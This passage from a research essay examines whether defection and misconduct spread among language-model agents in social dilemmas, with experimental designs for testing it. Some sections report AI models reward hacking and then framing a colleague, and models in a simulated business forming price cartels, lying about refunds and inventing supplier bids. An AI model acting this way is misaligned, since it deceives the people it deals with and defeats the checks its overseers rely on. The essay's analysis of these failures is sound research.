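Piche and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families to play three social dilemmas against copies of themselves, rewarding each player only for its own result. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, all the models initially scored higher than mutual defection yields, and training lowered their scores to that level. They ended up playing greedily in the other two games as well.

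In Trust-and-Split, the most elaborate of the games, two players divide coins over several rounds. In each round, one player values a coin at 10 and the other at 1, but neither knows at first which is which. They exchange messages and then state how many coins they want. Both do best in the long run by telling the truth and letting the player who values the coins more have them. The trained models learned to tell the truth and then ask for all the coins anyway, and they averaged 27.5 points a round against each other. Models rewarded instead for the two players' combined result averaged 49.9 against each other. When they played the greedy models, they got 17.5 and the greedy models got 50.6.

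Ordinary reinforcement learning leads to defection because each update treats the partner's current behaviour as fixed. If the partner doesn't reliably retaliate, defecting brings more reward, so training makes it more common. But the partner is learning too, and as it defects more, cooperating with it brings even less reward. Each update moves the model towards a best response, and the trained model defects even against a partner it has never met, which is a lasting change in its weights. The two explanations for B's defection can therefore both be true, since training can turn a best response into a lasting disposition.

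Training can also produce a conditional strategy. Piche and colleagues adapted a method called Advantage Alignment, which adds a term to the usual learning signal. The term strengthens actions that help the agent's partner after rounds that went well for the agent, and actions that hurt the partner after rounds that went badly. Pairs of agents trained with it averaged 2.96 points a round in the Prisoner's Dilemma, compared with 1.0 without it. These agents played much like tit-for-tat, and a new model trained to score as highly as possible against them learned to cooperate. However, two of eight training runs still ended in greedy play.

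An agent trained in this way will defect soon after its partner does, but the training, rather than the partner's defection, changed its disposition. The unexposed copy in any comparison must therefore have the same training. The change would be easy to undo in these experiments, because the researchers trained a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, and removing it would restore the original model. It is less clear how far the greed extends, because the main experiments tested each model in the game it had been trained on.

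### Whether learned cheating broadens

A model that learns to cheat in training might learn only that trick, or it might start to misbehave more generally. Most of the evidence concerns reward hacking, earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in the check instead of doing the task. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers found that models that learned to reward hack on programming tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Two later attempts to reproduce the finding had mixed success.

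Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four open models on programming problems whose checks had three known flaws. In one version, the prompt described the flaws and told the model not to exploit them. All four models still learned to exploit them under most training settings. The most misaligned runs from this version had average rates of misaligned behaviour between 4.0% and 6.4% across six tests of broader misalignment, and most of it came from a single test in which the model could frame a colleague. In another version, the models learned about the flaws from invented documents before the training, and one run framed the colleague 65% of the time.

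The researchers compared these models with others that had the same training but no working cheats. Without that comparison, they could have mistaken the effects of ordinary training for those of cheating. One of their small models drifted slightly towards misalignment even when it couldn't cheat, which makes its high score after cheating harder to interpret. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b barely changed in the version with the prompt, and it became significantly less misaligned in a third version that combined the prompt with the documents. Two of the four models became more misaligned from reading the documents alone, before they had cheated.

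*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a more consistent effect, with four or five training runs per condition. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, and the effect was smaller when the checks they trained on were harder to exploit. Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that the cheat is allowed, also reduced the effect, even though the model still learned to cheat and was rewarded for it. What spreads to other situations seems to depend on whether the cheating broke a rule when the model learned it. Training on invented documents beforehand did not give the same protection, even though the models behaved as if they had accepted what the documents said.

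Cheating can broaden into general misalignment through training, but it doesn't always, and the size of the effect varies a lot between models. This doesn't happen to an agent that only watches a teammate cheat, unless somebody later trains a model on what happened. Anderson expects accounts of the Hugging Face attack to end up in future training data, and notes that some OpenAI models interacted with the group during training. He doesn't expect a large effect from this one incident, but thinks repeated incidents could reinforce the tendency from one generation of models to the next.

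### A simulated business

Some misconduct in Vending-Bench, the simulated business in which Opus 4.8 kept its many notes, probably came from the models' weights. Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds, and used their control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Of these behaviors, Opus 4.8 showed only price-fixing, and less often.

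Anthropic gives a likely cause in its system card for Opus 4.8, the technical report published with the model. Opus 4.7 had been trained in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. Anthropic found that this training had unintentionally contributed to dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour, and removed it for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 behaved better but was worse at running a business. By Andon Labs' count, it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, and it accepted roughly twice the price when negotiating. Removing the training seems to have taken away useful suspicion as well as misconduct.

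Opus 4.7 and 4.8 ran the same kind of simulated business, so their weights are a natural place to look for the difference between them. The business training may not explain all of that difference, because the two models are separate releases that may differ in other ways. A controlled test would train two copies of one model, one with the business training and one without. Anderson overstates the result in writing that the bad behaviours "disappeared" when Anthropic removed the training. In one run, Opus 4.8 still considered whether a rival might report it for collusion, decided that the rules allowed it, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%.

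Andon Labs found that when Opus 4.8 declined to do something unethical, it seemed to be worried about the consequences, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had talked about ethics. If that is right, some of the improvement may be a best response to a penalty the model expected, and could vanish where it expects none. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, argues in *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* that the test is so obviously a simulation that a model might treat lying to a supplier like lying in the board game Diplomacy, where deceiving other players is part of the game. Misconduct in the test would then be weak evidence about how the model behaves when it thinks real people are involved.

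The misconduct returned in later models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5, released soon after Opus 4.8, as a step back towards the earlier models. In August, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 reached a record average balance of $11,182 while inventing bids from suppliers.

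## Other reasons one defection follows another

B may defect after A does without making a best response to A or becoming more antisocial. B may now expect less cooperation from agents in general, think that A's behaviour is allowed, or be copying a pattern in its context. A may also have had no influence on B. The two agents may share a prompt, they may have met because both were inclined to defect, or B's play may vary at random.

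### A lower opinion of everyone

Suppose A's defection leads B to expect less cooperation from everyone. B will then defect against a stranger in any game where it cooperates only with agents it expects to cooperate. By the definition in the previous section, that is a change of disposition, even though only B's forecast has changed. If B learns from a source it trusts that the stranger will cooperate, it should cooperate as readily as a copy of B that was never exposed to A's defection, whereas an agent that had become less willing to cooperate would still cooperate less readily than its unexposed copy.

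Economists have measured people's willingness to cooperate separately from their beliefs about what others will do. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) had 140 students play a public goods game, like the shared-pot game described earlier, in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens, and each token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to every member. In one part, the students filled in a table showing how much they would give for every average contribution the others might make, from 0 to 20, which measured their willingness to cooperate while holding beliefs fixed. In the other part, they played ten rounds in randomly reshuffled groups and stated each time what they expected the others to give.

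In the tables, 55% of the students gave more when others gave more, and 23% gave nothing regardless of what the others gave. The average contribution in the tables was about 1 token plus 0.425 tokens for each token the others gave. The researchers call this imperfect conditional cooperation because people only partly match what others give.

Contributions and expectations both fell in all six sessions. To find out what drove the decline, Fischbacher and Gächter simulated the game. Simulated players that formed expectations as the students did, but gave exactly what they expected others to give, kept contributing about 8 tokens, the level at which the students had started. Contributions fell only when the simulated players used the students' real tables. If everyone follows the average table and expects the last round's average to repeat, contributions fall from 8 tokens to 4.4 in round 2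 and 2.8 in round 3, and eventually level off near 1.7, even though the group has no free riders and nobody's rule changes.

Students in half of the sessions filled in the tables before the ten rounds, and students in the other half filled them in afterwards. The two sets of tables did not differ significantly. Students who had just seen cooperation collapse were about as willing to match others as students who had not yet played. If defection spreads among language models through beliefs alone, researchers should expect a similar result.

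Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, tried to make a similar separation with GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The models played in groups of ten with zero, one or two scripted agents that always gave everything, and each round they stated what they expected others to give. The scripted agents stopped the usual decline in giving, but when a group had two of them, the models gave less relative to what they expected from others. The researchers interpreted this as a deterioration in moral preference.

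Imperfect conditional cooperation would produce the same drop. A student following the average table gives 3.1 tokens when expecting others to give 5, a shortfall of 1.9, and 5.2 when expecting 10, a shortfall of 4.8. The shortfall grows even though the rule stays the same. To detect a change in willingness, researchers need to compare what agents give at the same expectation. In the study's other, more informative test, the researchers moved the models to a one-off game with nine strangers, keeping only a summary of their beliefs, and found that earlier contact with the scripted agents made no significant difference overall.

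A table filled in by a model may also be a poor guide to its play. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, collected such tables from Qwen 2.5 models. In the tables from the largest model, contributions rose by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token from others, which is close to the human range. A rule like that should make contributions fall in repeated play, and in a comparable human experiment they fell by 0.91 tokens a round. The models' contributions instead rose slightly on average at every model size. Teo concludes that the models do not revise their beliefs during the game. These models are old and fairly small, but until someone repeats the test on current ones, an unchanged table is weaker evidence of an unchanged disposition in a model than in a person.

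### Permission, copying and conformity

A's defection can also be evidence about the rules. If A does something that B thought was forbidden and nobody objects, B may reasonably conclude that it is allowed. In that case, B should stop when someone in authority says that the act is forbidden, even if no penalty is attached and A carries on. An agent that defects because it gains from defecting would have no reason to stop. Experiments described later test whether coding agents treat the acceptance of a cheat as permission to cheat.

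An agent can copy a defection without inferring anything. A language model produces text by continuing the text it has, so a record full of defections can make another one more likely whatever the payoffs are. Copying may also explain why Han and colleagues' model, after skipping a useful tool on easy problems, kept skipping it on hard ones. Researchers can test for copying by renaming the two actions partway through the game. B would keep defecting under the new name if defection were its best response, but not if it were only copying the old word. Researchers can also have A add a pointless phrase to every move. If B picks up the phrase as readily as the defection, it is probably copying both.

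Conformity means going along with the others, either because they probably know better or because they may disapprove of dissent. Hu, Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work that found strong conformity in language models, and their own experiment offers a possible example. GPT-4.1 usually gave less than it expected others to give. It gave more only when the group contained two of the scripted agents and everyone could see each player's contribution. The researchers suspect that it was seeking approval. If they are right, the effect should weaken when choices are private. Conformity should also depend on how many agents defect, so a single defector among many cooperators should have little influence unless the others start to follow it.

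### When A had no influence

Copies of the same model often act alike without any contact. Teo asked models to pick a number from 0 to 100, and the winner was whoever came closest to two-thirds of the group's average. The largest Qwen 2.5 model answered 44.44 almost every time. Similarly, agents A and B, with the same model and prompt, may both start defecting as the final round approaches, A slightly before B. If a common cause like this explains B's defection, B will defect just as often when the experimenter replaces A with a program that always cooperates.

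Selection can also look like influence. Similar people tend to form ties, which social network researchers call homophily. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students who become friends because both have recently been injured, and who both then change weight. An observer who doesn't know about the injuries could conclude that one friend's weight affected the other's. Agents that can choose their partners or message boards may sort themselves in a similar way. The Hugging Face attack is a possible case, since Anderson remarked that the OpenAI agents probably found their shared board while looking for ways to cheat. Under this explanation, B was inclined to defect before it met A, and the association disappears when an experimenter assigns partners at random.

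An agent can also switch from cooperation to defection by chance. One that cooperates at random 70% of the time, regardless of its partner, will cooperate in round 1 and defect in round 2 in 21% of games, so anyone looking for examples of cooperators turning into defectors will find plenty.

Some models play erratically. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), four small models played four repeated games. Without messages, the models changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time, whereas independent random choices with fixed odds would give 50% at most. Two of the models alternated almost mechanically, and usually both players in a pair made the same move. Two tit-for-tat players alternate only when their moves are opposite, so retaliation can't explain this pattern. When the players could exchange a one-sentence message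 before each round, switching fell to 18.9%.

Larger models can also give very different results in what should be the same test. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, twice ran groups made up of a single model, with no messages and no manager. Gemini 2.5 Flash contributed something 96% of the time in one experiment and 55.5% in the other. For DeepSeek V3, the figures were 64% and 97%. The small number of trials or some difference in the prompts may explain these gaps, which appeared without anyone introducing a defector.

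### The reflection problem

People who monitor deployed agents usually have only a record of who did what. The economist Charles Manski showed that such records can establish little about influence, a difficulty he called the reflection problem in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1991). In a later lecture, *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006), he compared it to seeing a person and a mirror image move together without knowing any optics. However long the observer watches, they cannot tell from the movements alone whether the person moves the image, the image moves the person, or something else moves both.

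A simplified version of his model shows why. Let m be the average rate of defection in a group, and let z measure how competitive the group's shared prompt is. Suppose each agent's expected rate of defection is βm + γz, where β is the strength of the other agents' influence and γ is the strength of the prompt's. Averaging over the group gives m = βm + γz, so m = γz/(1 − β). If β is 0 and γ is 0.6, agents have no influence on each other and m is 0.6z. If β is 0.5 and γ is 0.3, they influence each other strongly and m is again 0.6z. Both cases give the same rate of defection in every group, so more data of the same kind can't be used to tell them apart.

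If agents choose their own contacts, it is hard to tell whether one agent's defection caused another's, even when the agents are followed over time. Shalizi and Thomas (2010) proved in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* that homophily, contagion and the effects of individual traits generally can't be separated without strong assumptions.

A decline in cooperation across a whole group is even weaker evidence about the individuals in it. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) placed hundreds of language-model agents in a network where each played the Prisoner's Dilemma with its neighbours. Cooperation among agents running Meta's Llama 4 fell early and then levelled off, as it had among human players in the same set-up, but the agents adjusted to their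 neighbours by different rules than the humans did. Cooperation followed roughly the same pattern even when the researchers replaced a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random.

Experimenters can get around the reflection problem more easily with language models than with people. They can start identical copies of B, pair some with an A scripted to defect and others with an A scripted to cooperate, and repeat this until chance averages out. A difference between the two sets of copies must then come from A's behaviour, which rules out a common cause, selection and random variation. But B could still have changed its beliefs, taken A's defection as permission, copied A or changed in character. Manski noted that writers use "social norms", "conformity", "imitation" and "contagion" for what is statistically the same effect.

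### Is "norm contagion" the right name?

Two studies from 2026 report that cooperative agents made others cooperate. If cooperation can spread without a lasting change in the agents that follow, so can defection.

In a game run by Seyedin and colleagues, each of five agents gets 20 tokens a round, and every token contributed pays 0.32 to each member. Five copies of Alibaba's Qwen Plus, with no messages and no manager, never contributed. In groups with four other models, Qwen contributed in every round, averaging 19 tokens. The researchers call this "social norm contagion".

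The mixed groups also had messages and an elected manager who could punish and reward. In Qwen-only groups, messages alone raised the share of contributions from 0 to 62%, and messages with a manager raised it to 56–76%. Qwen's groupmates still seem to affect how much it contributes. When four copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played with one Qwen, with messages but no manager, 99.5% of all decisions over two twenty-round trials were contributions. Only one of the 200 decisions was not a contribution, so Qwen must have contributed in at least 39 of its 40 rounds. The group average was 19.5 tokens, so Qwen must have averaged about 17.5 or more, compared with 5.7 in Qwen-only groups with messages.

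Qwen could have had a selfish reason to contribute. When all five agents give everything, each gets 32 tokens. An agent that keeps its tokens while the others give gets 45.6, but if the others then stop, each gets 20. Under the grim trigger formula, contributing is a best response if Qwen expects the Claude agents to retaliate and the chance of another round is above 53%. Grok 3 was the other model that defected when grouped with its own kind. In unmanaged groups that contained both Qwen and Grok 3, both models' contributions drifted towards zero by round 20.

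Seyedin and colleagues argue that beliefs about the other players don't matter, because telling the models that they faced humans or AI systems changed almost nothing. But the models were told who the other players were, not what they would do, and most were already contributing almost all the time in that experiment. The researchers also liken Qwen's behaviour to conditional cooperation in people. That comparison counts against calling it contagion, because a conditional cooperator follows a fixed rule and its disposition hasn't changed. To show contagion, they would need to move Qwen from the Claude group back to a group of other Qwen copies and find that it contributed more than a copy that had never left.

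Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Align Once*, report an effect they call Alignment Propagation. Two teams of five agents play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, and each team discusses its move before deciding by majority vote. The researchers trained one Qwen3-14B agent, the "seed", on cooperative reasoning and persuasive dialogue from a larger model. Placing it among four untrained agents raised the team's cooperation rate from 24.8% to 62.2%.

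Part of this rise would occur even if the seed influenced no one, because the seed votes too. If the untrained agents voted independently, one guaranteed vote for cooperation would raise the rate from 24.8% to about 45%. An agent trained on general reasoning instead of cooperation also raised the rate, to 41%, although adding more such agents didn't raise it further. A separate public goods game measures influence more cleanly, because it has no vote and the researchers counted only the untrained agents' contributions. These rose from 58.5 to 65.8 with one seed and to 73.4 with four, so the influence is real, but it is smaller than the headline result.

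Hsing and colleagues attribute the effect to persuasion, because cooperation was only 38% when the seed could announce its vote but not argue for it. In the same test, a team of five with three or four silenced seeds voting to cooperate should cooperate every time, yet the reported rate is 50% and the two teams' joint score is 0. One team always cooperating and the other always defecting would give those figures. If the percentages are averages over both teams, they can't be compared with the 62.2%. Otherwise, silencing the seeds must have changed how they voted.

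The researchers also replaced the seeds with untrained agents once a team was cooperating steadily. Cooperation fell from 92.6% to 64.3% in one-seed teams and from 100% to 82.5% in three-seed teams. Both rates remained far above 24.8%, but three of the five voters in the three-seed teams were now newcomers that had never met a seed. A lasting change in the two remaining agents could only have worked by persuading at least one newcomer. The record of the previous round, which all five could see, is a simpler explanation. Hsing and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell the two explanations apart without a fresh game.

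Their other environment, a simulated world in which agents must trade to survive, comes closer to such a test because partners vary. When 20–50% of the population were trained altruists, neutral agents completed about 76–83% of their trades with altruists. They completed 34.8% of their trades with each other when there were no altruists, 34.5% when altruists made up a fifth of the population, and 38.2% when altruists made up half. The neutral agents therefore mostly responded to the partner they were trading with. There was some sign that cooperation spread more widely late in the runs with half altruists, where 55.3% of trades between neutral agents succeeded, compared with 17.9% without altruists.

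The same simulation shows how the reflection problem can arise in an experiment too. Neutral agents that completed five trades or fewer became more self-interested, and the researchers infer that early rejection made them pessimistic. But agents that became self-interested for some other reason would also have traded less, and those that starved early had less time to trade.

Hsing and colleagues found that the effect works in both directions. A seed trained to argue for defection cut cooperation among Llama 3.1 8B agents from 62% to 13%. They conclude that the disposition trained into the seed spreads to other agents. But they measured votes, and an agent can be persuaded to vote a certain way without adopting the seed's disposition. It would be safer to call this result "persuasion" and the Qwen result "conditional cooperation".

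### Predictions

The table shows how B should compare with an unexposed copy made before B met A. "Same" means the two behave alike on average, even if both defect. The new partner took no part in the original game. B keeps its context in the first two tests, and the last column assumes B has saved no notes. Lower expectations, inferred permission and copying can carry over to a new partner and then disappear when the context is cleared, just as a change of character stored only in the context would. Distinguishing these explanations requires the further checks described above, such as telling B what its partner will do.

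| Explanation for B's defection | New partner, same game | New partner, different game | Same game after a context reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to A | Same | Same | Same |
| Conditional strategy, such as tit-for-tat | Same | Same | Same |
| Lower expectations of agents in general | Defects more, unless it learns that the partner will cooperate | Defects more in a Stag Hunt; defects less in one-round Chicken if it wants points | Same |
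| Inferred permission | Defects more, unless told that defecting is forbidden | Defects more only if the same permission seems to apply | Same |
| Copying from the context | Defects more while the old moves are in view | Defects more only if the moves look similar | Same |
| Conformity | Same, once the original group is gone | Same | Same |
| Common cause | Same | Same | Same |
| Selection | Same | Same | Same |
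| Random variation | Same | Same | Same |
| More antisocial disposition | Defects more, even if it expects cooperation | Acts more selfishly across games, including Chicken | Defects more only if training has changed the weights |

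## Testing with a new partner

Researchers can learn more by giving B a new partner that doesn't know what happened in the earlier game than by adding rounds with A. If B has only adjusted to A, it should treat the new partner as an unexposed copy of B would.

### The procedure

1. Start several hundred copies of B with the same weights, instructions and settings.
2. Assign each copy a first partner at random. Half play a script that always defects, and half play a script that always cooperates. Both scripts run for the same number of rounds and send messages of the same length and tone.
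3. End the first game. Tell every copy, in the same words, that its partner has left and that it will now play someone who knows nothing about that game. Leave the record of the first game in the context.
4. Pair every copy with the same new partner, described identically, in the same game.
5. Compare how often the two groups cooperate on their first move.

The first move matters most because B makes it before the new partner has done anything. If the new partner reacts to B, it will respond differently to a copy that opens with defection than to one that opens with cooperation. By round 2, the groups differ in how their new partner has behaved as well as in how A did, so a small difference in opening moves can grow into what looks like a large difference in disposition.

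B can also change while playing a scripted cooperator. Das and Dube's model learned to exploit an opponent that never retaliated, and a copy that has learned this may defect against the next partner too, which would hide any carry-over from playing the defector. Keeping the first game short reduces the risk. Researchers can also add a third group that reads an equally long but uneventful record before meeting the new partner, to show which of the two scripts changed B's behavior.

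### The transfer ratio

The transfer ratio is the exposed group's drop in cooperation with the new partner, divided by its drop with the original one. Copies that met the cooperator cooperate with their first partner at rate c₁, and copies that met the defector do so at rate d₁. On the first move with the new partner, the same two groups cooperate at rates c₂ and d₂. The ratio is (c₂ − d₂)/(c₁ − d₁).

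Suppose that late in the first game, 80% of copies cooperate with the scripted cooperator and 20% with the scripted defector, a difference of 60 percentage points. With the new partner, 80% of the first group and 65% of the second open with cooperation, a difference of 15 points. The transfer ratio is 15/60, or 0.25, so a quarter of B's reaction to A carried over to the new partner. With 200 copies in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 15-point difference runs from about 6 to 24 points. Even if the 60-point difference were exact, the interval for the ratio would run from about 0.11 to 0.39.

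A ratio of 0 means that B reacted only to A, the defector, and a ratio of 1 means that B treated a stranger as badly as it treated A. The ratio is useless for an agent that hardly reacts to its partner, such as GPT-5 Nano, because the denominator would be close to zero.

A ratio above 0 doesn't show why B's behavior carried over. B may have lowered its expectations of everyone, concluded that defection is allowed, or copied its old moves. To check for lower expectations, researchers can tell a random half of the copies of B that the new partner will cooperate. If the carry-over disappears in that half, B was still willing to cooperate but had come to expect defection.

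In another version of the test, B plays A and C in the same game and chooses separately for each, as the agents of Chang and colleagues did. The choices must be separate because an agent with a single action for both opponents can't punish A without also harming C. A defects in half of the runs and cooperates in the other half. C cooperates in all of them and can't see what happens between A and B. B's treatment of A gives the denominator of the ratio and its treatment of C gives the numerator, and the game doesn't change in between. However, after the first round C has its own record with B, which gives B a reason to keep cooperating with C even if B has become warier of everyone else. C should therefore join only after A has defected.

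### When defecting against strangers is a best response

Even a ratio of 1 can come from an agent that is maximizing its own points. Suppose a fixed group of agents keeps meeting in random pairs, and none knows which agent it is facing. B can't single out A for punishment, but it can punish the whole group. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) shows that such a group can sustain cooperation even when each agent knows only its own experience. *Lecture 16* (Pei, 2023) sets out the rule that makes this work, the contagion strategy. An agent cooperates until it sees a defection in one of its own matches, and from then on it defects against everyone.

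An example with four agents shows why a self-interested agent might follow this rule. Two cooperators get 20 cents each, two defectors get 10 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator gets 30 while the cooperator gets 0. After every round, there is a 90% chance of another. If everyone cooperates, each agent can expect 200 cents in total. An agent that starts defecting can expect only about 137, because its victim defects against the next partner and within a few rounds everyone is defecting.

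Suppose A defects against B in round 1 anyway, while C and D cooperate with each other. In round 2, B gains 10 cents by defecting, whichever agent it meets. It gets 30 cents instead of 20 against C or D, and 10 instead of 0 against A.

B's only reason to cooperate is to keep its partner cooperative so that B can exploit it in the next round. B meets C or D with probability 2/3, and the other of the two meets A and turns to defection. If B cooperates with its partner, there is one cooperator left in round 3. B has a 1/3 chance of meeting it, and would get 30 cents from it instead of 10. Allowing for the 10% chance that the game ends first, cooperating is worth 2/3 × 1/3 × 0.9 × 20 = 4 cents. This is less than the 10 cents B gives up by cooperating, so B should defect against a stranger that has done nothing to it.

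Economists call this a contagious equilibrium. The contagion strategy is the rule that earlier made a disposition hard to define, and the example shows it can be the best strategy available.

Defecting isn't always the best response. Pei points out that an agent that has just seen the first defection may believe that only one other agent has started defecting, and may prefer to cooperate to slow the spread. Kandori's result therefore requires the loss from cooperating with a defector to be large enough, and the required loss becomes implausibly large as the group grows.

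In 1994, Ellison solved this problem by adding a random public signal that occasionally occurs and after which everyone returns to cooperation. If the punishment will soon end anyway, B gains less by slowing its spread, so B is more willing to punish. Ellison then showed that sufficiently patient players don't need the signal.

A new-partner test can rule out this explanation if B knows that the new partner comes from outside the original group and that neither of them will meet anyone from that group again. B's defection then can't spread through the community or come back to it, so B has no norm to enforce. Researchers could also tell a random half of the copies that the group is closed. If only that half shows the carry-over, it is probably strategic.

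Publicly announcing a fresh start would be another useful check in a closed group. Agents following Ellison's strategy would start cooperating again, but agents that had become antisocial would have no reason to.

The choice of game matters too. In a game Pei describes, a seller chooses high or low effort and a buyer chooses whether to trust. A buyer who has been cheated once gains nothing by distrusting the next seller if most sellers still make an effort, so the simple contagion strategy fails. If a cheated buyer distrusts new sellers anyway, that distrust is harder to explain as enforcement, but not impossible, because Deb and González-Díaz showed in 2019 that a more elaborate strategy with delayed punishments can sustain cooperation in large communities of this kind.

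### What people do with changing partners

In *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, Duffy and Ochs (2008) tested Kandori's idea on students, using the payoffs and the 90% continuation probability from the example above. They checked that a contagious equilibrium exists at these payoffs for every even group size from 2 to 30. In their main comparison, 14 people in a room either kept the same partner throughout each game or got a random, anonymous one every round.

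At the start, people cooperated about equally often with fixed partners (48% of the time) and random ones (43%). Over whole sessions, the rates were 54.9% with fixed partners and 7.5% with random ones. A cooperative equilibrium was possible under both kinds of matching, but people with random partners never established it, even in groups of six.

Three further sessions help to explain why. Before the random pairings began, the researchers asked each person how many of the 13 others would have to cooperate before they would too. Between 50% and 79% of the people in each session were conditional cooperators, who named a number, typically around 8. The rest said they would never cooperate. During the games, everyone also predicted how many others would cooperate in each round. Cooperation averaged only 4.3%, but the conditional cooperators' numbers and current predictions together correctly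 forecast 84% of their choices. Most people seem to have kept the same rule while their expectations of others' cooperation fell sharply.

In four sessions, the researchers switched between fixed partners and random pairings partway through. Groups that had learned to cooperate with fixed partners stopped almost immediately when the pairings became random. Groups that had first spent time defecting against random partners cooperated much more as soon as they got fixed ones, and may have learned to do so faster than groups without that experience. If widespread defection had made these people more antisocial, they should have cooperated less. But there were only two sessions in each direction, and everyone in a room had much the same experience, so we can't tell from these sessions what a single encounter with a defector does.

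#### Does cooperation travel beyond direct contacts?

Fowler and Christakis (2010), in *Cooperative behavior cascades in human social networks*, found that people carry some of their experience to new partners. They reanalysed a public goods experiment in which 240 people played six times in groups of four and never met the same person twice. For each extra unit that one member of a group gave, another member gave 0.19 units more in the next game, with new partners. Someone who had never met the original giver, but played with a person who had, gave 0.07 units more. Giving less also led others to give less.

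The experiment matched people at random, which rules out selection. But it didn't set their contributions, and lower expectations would produce the same pattern as a change of disposition. The researchers suggest that people mimic what they see. The effect was still 0.17 units five games later, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.33, but the experiment ended there, so it provides little evidence about how long such effects last. The estimates are also for what people would have given without the limits of 0 and 20 units, so actual contributions would change less.

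In *Cooperation and contagion in web-based, networked public goods experiments*, Suri and Watts (2010) placed 24 players in a network where each had five neighbours. Each round, every player chose one contribution, from 0 to 10 points, that was shared with all five. In one series, four of the players were programs that gave either everything or nothing, placed so that nearly every person had one as a neighbour. People gave more when the programs gave everything and less when the programs gave nothing.

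In another series, the researchers put the generous programs close together, so that some people were two steps away from them. The people next to the programs gave more than people did in games without programs, but the people two steps away gave slightly less. This may not contradict Fowler and Christakis, because their estimate at two steps was small. If a program gave 5 points more than a person would have, a person two steps away would give only about a third of a point more, which 20 games could easily fail to detect. Suri and Watts also tested only whether generosity spread beyond direct contacts, not whether defection did.

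People next to two generous programs gave less than people next to one. Suri and Watts attribute this to free riding, the temptation to keep one's own points when others already give plenty. This result is another reason to distinguish copies that met a scripted cooperator from copies that met nobody.

### Language models with new partners

In one part of SODE, Jung and colleagues put five copies of a model in a society where every pair repeatedly played a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents saw records of their earlier matches but could not tell which opponent was which. In some societies, they instructed two of the five agents to be "resilient cooperators", which forgive defections and don't betray their partner at the end. They measured how much the other three cooperated, compared with agents in a society without resilient cooperators.

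The table shows this change next to each model's conditional cooperation drop, which is how far its cooperation falls after a betrayal. The researchers measured the drop in separate games against scripted opponents. Like the denominator of the transfer ratio, it shows how strongly a model reacts to its current partner.

| Model | Conditional cooperation drop | Change in the other agents' cooperation |
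|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 93 points | +14.2 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B (distilled) | 47 points | +11.8 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 14 points | −8.9 points |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 9 points | +0.9 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −28 points | −11.5 points |

The models that react most strongly to their partners gained the most from having cooperators around. Llama, which cooperates more after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation, became less cooperative. Both results are what one would expect if the agents were simply responding to their current partner, because each of the three played half of its matches against a resilient cooperator. Only Gemma clearly doesn't fit this pattern. Finding a carry-over would require looking separately at the matches the three played among themselves, or better, at their first moves in those matches. Even then, a carry-over might be strategic, because the society is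 closed and anonymous, much like the one in Kandori's theory.

Another part of SODE shows why every copy must get the same description of its new partner. Models played single rounds against strangers with a public score for past cooperation. The reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones, and the other models 37 percentage points more often. If one group's description made the new partner sound even slightly more trustworthy, the resulting difference in cooperation could be mistaken for a carry-over.

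*Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) directly measured first moves with unknown partners. Six copies of a model, in two teams of three, played a tournament of repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. In the first round of each match, the prompt concealed the opponent's name and team. The researchers ran three versions of the tournament, repeating each five times for every model. In the first version, every agent played all the others and aimed for the highest personal score. In the second, agents played only the rival team and aimed for the highest team score. In the third, they played everyone and pursued both goals.

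| Model | Personal score | Team score | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 27% | 26% | 39% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 29% | 29% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 61% | 71% | 65% |

The percentages show how often agents cooperated on the first move. Tonini and Galke conclude that combining repeated play with competition between teams makes some models more cooperative towards strangers. The payoffs could explain this more simply. In the third version, two of an agent's five opponents were teammates, so an unknown opponent had a 40% chance of being a teammate, whereas in the second version it was always a rival. Cooperating with a teammate raises the team's total from 5 points to 6 if the teammate cooperates and from 2 to 5 if it defects.

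Some of these agents had met defectors in earlier matches, and a written strategy plan could carry lessons from one match to the next. But the defections arose during play, and an agent may have provoked them. Comparing betrayed agents with the others would therefore mix the effect of betrayal with differences in how the agents had played.

In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) tested five small open models with fixed and changing partners. In the earlier human data they used as a benchmark, people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing ones. None of the models showed a drop of that size. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in all 100 rounds in both conditions, Gemma 7B fell only from 93% to 88%, and Phi Mini rose from 28% to 50%.

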